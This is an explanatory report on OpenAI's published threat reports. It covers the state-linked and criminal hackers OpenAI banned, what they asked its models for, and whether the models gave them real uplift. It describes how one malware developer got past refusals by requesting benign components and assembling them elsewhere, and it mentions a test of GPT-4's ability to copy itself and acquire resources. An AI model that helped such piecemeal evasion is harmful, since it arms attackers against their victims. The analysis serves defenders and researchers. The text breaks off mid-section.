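# What OpenAI's threat reports say about hackers' use of its models

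## What are OpenAI's threat reports, and what did the first one disclose?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on people it has banned for using its models to hack, defraud, spy on or covertly influence others. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, came out on 14 February 2024 and covered five hacking groups affiliated with four governments. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by October 2025. The series has continued through 2026.

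OpenAI takes its vocabulary from the security industry. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. A state-linked actor is one that investigators connect, with varying confidence, to a government. Each security company assigns its own names to these groups, so one group may have three or four. Microsoft's names, which OpenAI used in its first disclosure, end in a weather word that indicates the country: Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea and Blizzard for Russia.

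Much of the series has little to do with hacking, which means getting into computers, networks or accounts without permission. Hackers often begin with phishing, which uses messages to trick a person into revealing a password or opening a malicious file. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at chosen people. Hackers then direct the machines they have broken into through servers and software known as command and control. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines an influence operation as an attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind it. The people running one may never break into anything. Scammers use deceit to get money. The three activities overlap somewhat, since a phishing email and a romance scam both need fluent, plausible text. But they leave different evidence, since anyone can look up how many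 people shared a post, while a break-in may stay hidden for months.

### How a case gets into a report

Most of the hacking cases whose origin OpenAI has explained began with a lead from outside the company. All three hacking cases in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) followed a tip. One tip concerned malicious emails sent to OpenAI's staff. The company examined the servers and addresses the senders relied on and found ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure. Published research can also provide a lead. OpenAI opened an inquiry into a Russian influence operation after its investigators read a quarterly report by Meta. The company also searches its own traffic. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), OpenAI credited a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with catching a malware developer who had opened a new account for each small change to the code,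 but it did not explain how the process works.

A team of analysts, investigators and security engineers then examines the accounts, OpenAI explained at a public event, *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025). The investigators use ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarize what the account holders wrote. OpenAI says its AI tools have cut some steps from days to minutes, though people still make the judgments.

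Those judgments can be difficult because many of the requests look ordinary. OpenAI places requests such as debugging code or translating an email in a "gray zone" because they can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks and why. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company wrote that it looks at patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges. Information about an account can also help show whether a routine coding question is malicious. In one case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside researchers, had also sent phishing messages.

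Attribution, the judgment of who is behind an operation, rests on similar clues: the language of the prompts, the hours when the accounts are active, the choice of targets, and servers that match earlier operations. OpenAI's confidence varies. For one set of Korean-language accounts, it listed several clues that fit North Korea but declined to attribute the accounts itself. In October 2024 it relied on assessments from unnamed "credible" sources, which a reader cannot check. Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, warned at the same public event against concluding that a government controls an operation just because the operation serves its interests. His example was a Russian operation that pushed Kremlin themes but also wrote promotional material for unlicensed gambling. He thought it resembled a public-relations firm with several clients.

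After a ban, OpenAI passes indicators to other companies and sometimes publishes them. An indicator is a trace, such as a web address or a file path on a server, that defenders can use to recognize the same attacker elsewhere. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes how OpenAI found addresses hosting malicious files unknown to security vendors. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of vendors now detect the files. Investigators also feed what they learn into OpenAI's detection systems and model training. A banned operation may still continue without OpenAI's models. Nimmo described an influence network that stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it, then resumed with text that did not come from OpenAI's models.

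### The format, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's first disclosure gave each group a single bullet point. By October 2024 OpenAI was writing longer case studies with recurring headings, adapted from a framework of "actor, behavior and content" associated with the research company Graphika. The "actor" section describes who OpenAI thinks the users were, and "behavior" describes how they worked and with what tools. "Completions", the technical term for what a model generates in reply to a prompt, covers what the users asked for and, less often, what they got. "Impact" gives OpenAI's estimate of the effect the activity had. The headings have changed slightly since then. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) replaced "completions" with "platform operations".

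Under the impact heading, OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-step Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spread beyond its own accounts. It has no such scale for hacking and instead writes a few sentences, generally on whether the model gave the hackers anything they could not have found elsewhere.

OpenAI usually sees only part of an operation. In October 2024 it observed that threat actors mostly used its models in an intermediate phase, after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished malware or posts. The company can watch somebody debug a program but usually cannot see whether it later ran on a victim's machine. In October 2025 it wrote of one malware developer that it could not verify any activity off its platform. The same problem affects the scam cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February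 2026) cautioned that the main evidence for one fraud ring's takings was what the scammers themselves had typed.

Hacking has never filled more than half of the case studies in the six larger reports below.

| Report | Case studies | Labeled as hacking | Main other subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 11 | 3 | Influence operations |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | 8 | 1 | Influence operations, scams, surveillance |
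| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | 2 | Influence operations, job fraud |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 7 | 3 | Scams, surveillance, influence operations |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 0 | Scams, influence operations |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | Influence operations |

The February 2026 report has a case on Chinese "cyber special operations", the operators' term for covert propaganda and harassment of dissidents rather than hacking. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign built around a dubious think tank, which Quiroz-Gutierrez described in August in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026). It also disclosed a Cambodian fraud operation, which TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, OpenAI reported on Russian and Iranian influence operations that hid behind front organizations, according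 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so a report that mentions no hackers is weak evidence that they have stopped using its models. It called the October 2024 cases a "sample" but did not explain how it chose them. The reports also don't give the number of accounts that investigators examined or cleared, and the hacking cases usually refer to "a cluster" or "accounts" without saying how many were banned. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can work out how common hacking is among its users or whether the published cases are typical. Anthropic, a rival developer, discloses somewhat more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic's transparency page includes the number of accounts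 banned for breaking its usage policy. That total would not show how many of the accounts were banned for hacking.

OpenAI also has its own reasons to publish. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* lists showing policymakers that they can regulate themselves among AI companies' motives, along with helping other defenders. The first motive makes the missing figures matter more, though it is no reason to disbelieve a particular case.

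### The disclosure of 14 February 2024

The first five cases came from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, whose security researchers follow more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them working for states. The researchers collected activity from infrastructure they had already tied to known groups and shared it with OpenAI, which closed the accounts it identified. This method could easily have missed a group that Microsoft had never identified, or one that reached ChatGPT through an unfamiliar connection. Both companies published on the same day, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives much more detail.

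Forest Blizzard, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, is a Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of the GRU. Its targets include defense, transport, energy and government bodies, and Microsoft considers its work significant support for Russia's war in Ukraine. The group asked OpenAI's models about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. It also asked for help with basic scripts for handling files and selecting data.

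The North Korean group Emerald Sleet, also known as Kimsuky or Velvet Chollima, poses as universities and non-governmental organizations to get experts on North Korea to correspond with it. It asked the models to identify think tanks and specialists and to draft text suited to spear phishing, which closely fits that tactic. It also asked for explanations of publicly reported software flaws, including "Follina", a weakness in a Microsoft support tool, and for help with simple scripts and web technologies.

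Crimson Sandstorm, also known as Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten and Yellow Liderc, is an Iranian group that Microsoft connects to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It has targeted the defense, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology sectors since at least 2017. The group had the models write phishing emails, including one that pretended to come from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also sought code for web scraping and for communicating with remote servers. OpenAI wrote that the group was "researching common ways malware could evade detection". Microsoft went further, saying the group tried to get help developing code that would evade detection and to learn how to switch off antivirus software. Neither company reported whether those attempts succeeded.

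Two of the groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon, also called Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel or BRONZE UNIVERSITY, targets governments, universities, communications networks and energy companies, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It also takes an interest in critics of China's policies. It used the models to research companies and security tools, debug code, generate scripts, and produce translations and messages that could help it win a target's trust. Microsoft also reported some requests, not mentioned in OpenAI's bullet point, about advanced commands and deeper system access of the kind an attacker needs after a break-in.

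Salmon Typhoon, also called APT4 or Maverick Panda, has a history of targeting American defense contractors, government agencies and makers of cryptographic technology. Through 2023 it used the models like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent individuals and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and fix coding errors, and asked about common ways to hide a running process on a computer. When the group requested potentially malicious code, the model declined. This is the only refusal either company mentioned in the five cases.

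Microsoft had found no "significant attacks" using the language models it monitored closely, and no particularly novel techniques. It described the activity as "early-stage, incremental moves" worth exposing to other defenders. OpenAI likewise wrote of "limited, incremental capabilities", citing earlier tests of its GPT-4 model. Press coverage sounded more alarming. The headline of *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024), an Associated Press story, ended with "offensive cyberattacks". The story quoted Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, who said, "Of course bad actors are using large-language models".

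### Microsoft's categories

Microsoft also proposed labels for what hackers do with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It intended them as additions to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogs of attackers' methods. The appendix to its post lists nine labels. The last two rows below are in its profiles of the groups but not in the appendix.

| Label | Meaning | Groups in February 2024 |
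|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on targets and technologies | All except Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or fixing short programs | All five |
| LLM-aided development | Building larger tools, including malware | None |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating or writing messages to manipulate people | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
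| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding or finding software flaws | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Refining the code an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity look normal | Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around access controls | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Planning operations and modifying tools | None |
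| LLM-refined operational command techniques | Commands for use inside a system | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | Translating technical terms and papers | Salmon Typhoon |

Four of the nine labels in the appendix had no example among the five groups. Microsoft based the list partly on other potential misuse.

OpenAI adopted the scheme in October 2024, when it also used a label that is not on Microsoft's list, for activity after a break-in. In June 2025 it added another for profiling network infrastructure. The labels give its hacking cases a common vocabulary, but they classify requests by task, not by how dangerous the request was or how much the answer helped. For example, in October 2024 OpenAI labeled as reconnaissance both a question about which website-management systems are popular abroad and one about how to find software still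 exposed to a critical, widely known flaw.

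## Which hackers appear in the later reports, and what did they ask for?

Both of those questions came from SweetSpecter, one of three hacking groups in OpenAI's October 2024 report. Over the following year, the company published six more hacking cases. Most requests in the nine cases concerned routine hacking work, such as looking up known software flaws, fixing code and writing messages. OpenAI was often less certain about who was making the requests.

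### October 2024: three groups found through tips

OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary". As in the other two October cases, the company relied on an unnamed source to match the group to ChatGPT accounts. SweetSpecter emerged in 2023 and had previously targeted political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. In May 2024 OpenAI learned that the group was emailing malicious files to OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of error messages while a remote-access trojan installed itself in the background. The trojan would have let the attacker control the computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails, and the company described the attempt as unsuccessful.

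The people using the ChatGPT accounts asked about flaws in various programs, looked for ways into a prominent carmaker's systems, and wanted help with software to send text messages to chosen numbers. They also asked which subjects would interest government employees and what to name an attachment so that filters wouldn't block it. These requests fit a phishing campaign, but OpenAI did not connect any of them to the emails aimed at its own staff.

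CyberAv3ngers has a clearer link to a government, since public reporting ties it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The group attacks industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment in water systems, factories and power networks. OpenAI's list of the group's recent attacks included a break-in at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 and a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, the following month. OpenAI did not connect either attack to ChatGPT.

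The group often gets in through default or weak passwords, and its users asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of several industrial devices. They also asked for lists of electricity companies, contractors and common controllers in Jordan, and about debugging, disguising code, and collecting passwords from a computer after a break-in. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), a standalone version of the case, says an attacker would once have found much of this information with a search engine. Investigators learned from the questions about products that nobody had publicly reported as targets of the group.

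The third group, STORM-0817, was developing surveillance software for Android phones. OpenAI placed the group in Iran but did not name a sponsor. The software was "relatively rudimentary" and unfinished. The group designed it to collect contacts, call logs, location and files, including files received through messaging apps, and asked ChatGPT to help debug both the app and the server that would receive the data. The group also worked on a program to gather details about an Instagram user's followers, and apparently tested it on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. It also had ChatGPT translate the LinkedIn profiles of people at Pakistan's National Center for Cyber Security into Persian. OpenAI reported no infected phones, and it mentioned no refusals in any of the three cases.

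### February 2025: Emerald Sleet again, perhaps

The only hacking case in the February 2025 report concerned accounts "potentially associated" with North Korean groups. OpenAI acted on a tip from an industry partner. Some accounts used methods consistent with those of Velvet Chollima, also known as Emerald Sleet. Others were potentially related to an actor that a credible source had linked to Stardust Chollima, also known as APT38 or Sapphire Sleet.

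The users asked for help with publicly available tools for guessing the passwords of remotely accessible computers and for controlling machines from a distance. They also asked for code to bypass security warnings and for ways to phish cryptocurrency investors and traders. OpenAI wrote that the model either refused or offered nothing novel, but did not say which requests the model refused. While debugging code for Macs, one user revealed the addresses of the malicious files that OpenAI reported to a scanning service. OpenAI did not report any victims.

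OpenAI had closed Emerald Sleet's accounts in February 2024. If the match is right, the group was using ChatGPT again within about a year, so the ban had made access harder but hadn't ended it. But similar methods are fairly weak evidence that the same people had returned. OpenAI also pooled the requests from both sets of accounts, so it is impossible to tell whether Emerald Sleet asked for anything more ambitious than it had in 2024.

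### June 2025: a lone developer and two Chinese groups

OpenAI used the name ScopeCreep for malware built by a Russian-speaking developer. It did not link the developer to a government or a criminal group. This was the developer who opened a new account for each small change to the code. The malware was disguised as a popular tool that adds a crosshair to video games. Installing the fake version started a chain of downloads that ended with a program that stole saved passwords and login tokens.

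The developer asked ChatGPT to help fix faulty connections, prepare the command-and-control server for regular use and make antivirus software ignore the program. The developer also asked about an alert that would announce each new victim on Telegram, a messaging service. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the error and the code into ChatGPT, which let investigators see servers already in operation. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) says the company worked with the code-hosting provider to take down the fake tool. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, so the program had probably reached some computers, but OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution. The report does not mention any refusals.

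The other June case covered accounts that used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda, or APT5, and Vixen Panda, or APT15. Other investigators have publicly attributed both groups to China. The users wrote in Chinese and English, and OpenAI said it had an "unusually broad" view of their work. Some looked for public information on US Special Operations Command, the locations of satellite ground stations, government identity cards and the networks that carry classified American communications. Others wanted help with scripts for guessing passwords and scanning servers, or with setting up firewalls and private networks. One user was writing code to control a fleet of Android phones that would post and "like" content on social media.

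The most ambitious request came from a user who researched how to have a language model read the results of a network scan, propose the next commands and then read their results. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) does not record whether the user built a working version. The accounts' users also asked for help running DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on their own machines. OpenAI reported no refusals in this case and no effect on a victim.

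### Fake IT workers and other borderline cases

Two reports describe schemes in which people used false identities to get remote technology jobs. OpenAI said in its February 2025 report that it had banned "dozens of accounts" over one such scheme. The users used its models to write résumés and cover letters, invent referees, and generate answers during job interviews. Once hired, they used ChatGPT to do the work and to explain why they avoided video calls. They also used it to write posts recruiting people who would host company laptops at home.

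By June 2025 the operators were trying to generate the résumés automatically. OpenAI distinguished core operators from contractors, some of whom appeared to be in Africa. It could not determine anyone's nationality, but found their behavior consistent with schemes that other investigators had tied to North Korea.

These workers use fraud to get a company's permission to enter its systems. OpenAI labels the cases deceptive employment, and the count below leaves them out. Some requests still came close to hacking. In the June case, users asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country and how to avoid its security software. OpenAI could not assess whether the schemes had succeeded. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that North Korea has potentially made hundreds of millions of dollars from the wider practice, according to the US Justice Department, but that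 figure does not show how much ChatGPT contributed.

Hacking also appears in cases that OpenAI classifies as something else. A likely Chinese operation posed as a consulting firm, and its users asked basic questions about tools for attacking networks. OpenAI judged from these questions that they had little expertise, and the model gave them only general explanations. In a surveillance case from February 2025, somebody used ChatGPT to write an apparent performance review that claimed credit for phishing emails sent on behalf of clients in China. OpenAI saw no evidence that AI had produced those emails.

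### October 2025: Russian-speaking criminals and Korean-language accounts

The October 2025 report has the only hacking case that OpenAI attributed to criminals. OpenAI's investigators saw the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups, and concluded that one operator was running several accounts. The operator was developing a remote-access trojan and programs for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Many of the requests required detailed knowledge of Windows, while others were simple, such as generating passwords in bulk.

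OpenAI gave more detail about refusals here than in any other hacking case. The model refused direct requests for malicious content, including a keylogger (which records what somebody types) and code to exploit a software flaw. The operator then asked for components that were not malicious in themselves and, OpenAI thought, probably assembled them elsewhere. The operator still got useful code, some of it for hiding programs from security software and reading passwords saved in a browser. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) records no verified use against a victim.

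Users devoted each Korean-language account to a narrow task, such as configuring a private network or adapting a browser extension for Apple computers. Users across the cluster also worked on malware, scripts to steal browser passwords, and imitations of the tests websites use to check that a visitor is human. They drafted phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency, that appeared to come from government bodies or financial companies.

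The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that Trellix, a security company, had described. The language and working hours were also consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to attribute the accounts. It noted that it blocks access from North Korea. It found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious files in Trellix's report. OpenAI did not describe any particular refusal in this case, although it wrote in the report's summary that the models "consistently refused outright malicious requests".

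### A worked example: the Chinese-language phishing accounts

In the remaining October 2025 case, "Phish and Scripts", OpenAI described a group that used ChatGPT at several stages of its work. The group overlapped with threat actors that the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint call UTA0388 and UNK_DROPPITCH, respectively. It included the account whose registration address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The users wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organizations tied to ethnic and political groups that criticize the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered this consistent with hacking done to meet the Chinese government's intelligence needs, but it did not name an agency or explain how the users might be connected to one.

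Much of the work was writing phishing emails. A user would ask for a short, formal message from an invented academic, industry contact or conference organizer. The user would then ask the model to adjust the tone, replace words with ones used in the target's region, or add a reference to a particular institution. The group wrote in English, Japanese, and both simplified and traditional Chinese. Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan, so a message in simplified ones could look out of place there.

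The users were less careful about other details. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the standalone version of this case, notes that they left implausible sample contact details in their email signatures. A recipient who read the signature closely might have spotted the fraud, even if the rest of the email seemed natural.

The group also asked ChatGPT to draft and repair software for sending commands to a computer after a break-in and receiving the results. They wanted the traffic encrypted and made to look like ordinary web browsing. They asked for help finding out which antivirus program a computer was running, stopping selected programs, and installing free network scanners. Details of the code matched malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. OpenAI took this as a sign that the group was using ChatGPT to support its main malware rather than side projects.

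OpenAI judged the developers "technically competent but unsophisticated". They discussed the finer points of an encryption method with the model at length, then used a simple key that never changed. A defender who recovers that key from one copy of the malware may be able to read the traffic the key was meant to protect.

The users also researched how to automate phishing with DeepSeek. They wanted a system that would analyze web pages, extract a list of people to email and generate text likely to interest each one. This would have replaced the message-by-message editing they were doing in ChatGPT. OpenAI could not confirm whether they built the system or which model they would have used.

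OpenAI said the group mainly sought speed and fluency, and did not list any specific refusals. It did not establish whether the phishing messages sent from the registered email address contained text from ChatGPT, or whether anybody fell for them. Volexity investigated the emails and published a separate account.

### How many of the hackers were state-linked?

In the table below, each of the five groups from February 2024 is one case, and so is each later case study that OpenAI labeled as hacking, however many groups or accounts it covered. A case is state-linked if OpenAI connected the users to a government, even tentatively or by citing other investigators. It is criminal if OpenAI connected them to criminal groups. The users' language or country of origin is not enough for either category.

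| Report | Case | Link given by OpenAI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon, Crimson Sandstorm, Emerald Sleet, Forest Blizzard | Affiliated with China, Iran, North Korea or Russia | State-linked (5 cases) |
| October 2024 | SweetSpecter | Suspected to be based in China | Unclear |
| October 2024 | CyberAv3ngers | Reported affiliation with Iran's Revolutionary Guard | State-linked |
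| October 2024 | STORM-0817 | Based in Iran | Unclear |
| February 2025 | Emerald Sleet and Stardust Chollima | Potential association with North Korean groups | State-linked |
| June 2025 | ScopeCreep | Russian-speaking | Unclear |
| June 2025 | Vixen and Keyhole Panda | Infrastructure related to groups attributed to China | State-linked |
| October 2025 | Russian-speaking malware developer | Apparent affiliation with criminal groups | Criminal |
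| October 2025 | Korean-language accounts | Clues fit North Korea, but no attribution | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Chinese-language phishing accounts | Consistent with Chinese intelligence needs | State-linked |

This gives nine state-linked cases, one criminal and four unclear, though the result depends somewhat on the rule. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) has "China-linked" in its heading and OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) has "Iran-linked", but neither page connects the hackers to a government. Both groups chose targets that would interest a government, and including them would bring the state-linked total to eleven. ScopeCreep, which stole passwords from video game players, may well be ordinary crime.

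No count of the cases can show which kind of hacker misuses the models most, partly because of where OpenAI's leads came from. Nine of the fourteen cases began with Microsoft's research or a tip from someone else outside OpenAI, and all nine involved groups that security researchers already tracked by name. OpenAI credited only one case to its own detection process: ScopeCreep, which has no known sponsor. Tips would have been much less likely to lead OpenAI's investigators to a criminal whom no security company was following.

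The security companies that supply such leads also favor some kinds of cases over others. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined 700 public reports on hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them published by security companies. Few of the companies' reports discussed attacks on civil society. The paper argues that companies use public reports as advertising, and therefore favor unusual methods and prominent victims. Its findings show that published cases can be a poor sample of the attacks taking place. The study compared kinds of victim, however, so it does not prove that companies neglect criminals in favor of states.

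OpenAI then chooses which cases to publish, and the criminal share of those cases also depends on how they are labelled. Its reports contain many fraud cases, including scam networks that it traced to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. These are crimes but do not count as hacking, and including them would greatly increase the criminal share.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. The October 2025 criminal case apparently had one operator, while the Vixen and Keyhole Panda case involved "multiple threat actors", but each counts as one case. Anthropic's researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted accounts instead. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. These were only a subset of the banned accounts, chosen because they had enough detail to classify the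 techniques. The figure cannot be converted into a number of cases at OpenAI, but it suggests how many accounts may be behind a handful of published cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) also includes politically motivated individuals, a type of hacker missing from OpenAI's fourteen cases, alongside suspected state groups and criminals.

Hackers who run a model on their own computers do not appear in either company's records. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called OpenAI's June 2025 report a "brief window" because he expected threat actors to switch to running their own models within a year. He offered no evidence for the timing, but the users of the Vixen and Keyhole Panda accounts were already asking ChatGPT how to do this.

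## Do the reports show that the models gave hackers little new capability?

None of the techniques OpenAI described in its fourteen hacking cases appears to have been new, which is fairly good evidence that the models didn't give hackers new techniques. But the reports don't show that the models saved hackers little time, money or skill, because OpenAI hasn't published any measurement of that. Since 2024, OpenAI's wording has moved from one of these claims to the other.

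### How the wording changed

| Report | OpenAI's claim | What OpenAI compared the models with |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | "Limited, incremental capabilities" | Public tools that do not use AI |
| October 2024 | No "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating "substantially new malware" | In one case, "multiple publicly available resources" |
| October 2025 | "No evidence" of "novel offensive capabilities" | Public resources and "well-documented public techniques" |

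"Limited" describes how much the models help, and "novel" describes the kind of help. A novel offensive capability is one that the hackers could not have got from public sources or ordinary tools. If a model lets a group write a hundred convincing phishing emails a day instead of ten, it has helped the group a great deal without giving it a novel capability.

By October 2025 OpenAI had dropped "limited" from its description of hacking. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese-language phishing group sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows", but did not estimate how much the group gained. Incremental help makes an existing task faster, cheaper or less prone to error, and many small gains can add up to a large one.

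OpenAI also changed what it compares its models with. In February 2024 it compared GPT-4 with "non-AI powered tools". The later reports refer to public resources without excluding AI, and by 2025 those resources included capable models that anyone could download. If OpenAI counts such models, it could describe a capability as nothing new even if hackers can get it only from AI.

OpenAI was inconsistent about how certain it was. The October 2025 summary says that investigators "found no evidence" of novel capabilities, which leaves open the possibility that they missed some. In the phishing case, OpenAI said that its model "did not introduce" any, without explaining what justified the stronger wording.

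### What the GPT-4 testers found

OpenAI based its first claim partly on tests it had commissioned before releasing GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 for red teaming, in which testers look for flaws by using an attacker's methods. The experts tested early versions of the model and versions whose safeguards were still in development.

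Cybersecurity specialists tested whether GPT-4 could help find, assess and exploit software flaws. It could explain some flaws if the program was short enough for the model to read at once, but it did poorly at writing code to exploit them. Others tested it on phishing and choosing targets. It was poor at listing targets and using recent information, but it wrote realistic messages when testers gave it background on a target. One tester used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees.

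OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and worse at finding unknown flaws. It also thought the model might speed up some work, such as summarizing stolen data. These findings fit the five groups' requests in February 2024, which were mostly for research, translation and simple code.

The tests were qualitative. The cybersecurity section reports no success rates and doesn't compare people working with and without the model, and OpenAI cautioned that the wider exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation. Separately, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, and gave it tasks that included a phishing attack on a particular person. The center's main test was whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources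 without help. It found the model ineffective at this, but had not tested the final version.

In its October 2024 report, OpenAI cited a newer assessment of GPT-4o. The company had not seen that model "materially advancing" the exploitation of flaws in real systems. OpenAI based its October 2025 claim on the cases themselves.

### The evidence in OpenAI's favor

The hackers mostly added ChatGPT to work they were already doing. OpenAI observed this "repeatedly" across different types of operation, and its October 2025 report described the hacking methods as well-known and conventional. The users asked about published flaws, free scanning tools and default passwords. The best reason to believe that the models gave hackers little new capability is that an investigator can compare such requests, and the code in the replies, with public techniques without seeing a victim's computer.

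Mistakes such as the phishing group's fixed encryption key also suggest that access to a model did not make the operators experts. Other users already knew a lot. OpenAI found that the ScopeCreep developer understood the inner workings of Windows and took some care to avoid exposure. A model probably saves such a person time more than it supplies missing knowledge. But operators who make clumsy mistakes may be unable to run the operation without a model, in which case the mistakes would suggest that it helped them more.

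Refusals are weaker evidence that the models gave hackers little new capability. OpenAI or Microsoft reported refusals in only three of the fourteen cases. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, not that the model was unable to help. The Russian-speaking malware developer got useful code despite the refusals.

### What OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI has acknowledged that it sees little of what happens outside ChatGPT. In February 2025 it wrote that it saw "only a small portion" of one fake-worker scheme and would need information from others to assess the impact. But it argues that AI companies have a "unique vantage point" because they can watch preparations that email providers and social networks miss.

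That is true, but evidence of hackers' preparations doesn't show what resulted from them. Investigators can sometimes connect the two. Anthropic found that samples of one Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a scanning service, within two hours of Claude, Anthropic's model, generating the code. But an upload there doesn't prove that the program infected anyone. The lack of evidence about results weakens any claim that the help was small more than it weakens the claim about novelty, which investigators can partly check from the code.

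Hackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI can detect a malicious project made up of innocent-looking questions by looking for patterns of behavior, but only if it receives enough of the questions.

In IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI*, Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of the deepfake-detection company Resemble.ai, said that bad actors were "hopping between models when they get banned". Ahmed has a commercial interest in this argument, but OpenAI reported the same trend. OpenAI recommends that AI companies share what they find. For example, after Anthropic exposed one influence operation, OpenAI could link the operation to people it had banned the year before. None of OpenAI's hacking cases includes a comparable record of what the hackers obtained from another company's model.

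The most careful hackers may never appear in the reports. When OpenAI published the first cases, it admitted that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. Careful hackers can still be caught, as the ScopeCreep case shows. But nobody can count the people OpenAI missed, and they may well be more skilled than those it caught.

The tests behind the first claim may also be out of date. Schneier wrote in June 2025 that "last year the models weren't good enough for these sorts of things". He gave no test results, but if he was right, those tests had little bearing on the models hackers were using by then.

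### Why the missing comparison matters

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the difference between what hackers achieve with a model and what the same hackers would have achieved without it. They could measure it by giving similar tasks to two groups of equally skilled people, only one of which had the model, and comparing how many tasks each group finished and how long they took. OpenAI's threat reports contain no such comparison, and the company can offer only its capability tests and its investigators' judgment instead.

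Faster access to public information can matter, and OpenAI has treated it as a risk when the information is about weapons. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI called the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information a "key risk driver". If that reasoning holds for weapons, it is hard to dismiss for hacking, although the possible harm is very different.

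Two sets of outside evidence from 2025 are relevant to whether speed and fluency make a practical difference. One is about a group that OpenAI also investigated, and the other comes from Anthropic.

### Volexity's view of the phishing group

Volexity saw what UTA0388, the group that overlaps with the Chinese-language phishing accounts OpenAI described, sent to its targets. Callum Roxan, Killian Raimbaud and Steven Adair wrote Volexity's report, *APT Meets GPT* (2025), according to Malpedia, a malware reference site. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable, patient hacking group.

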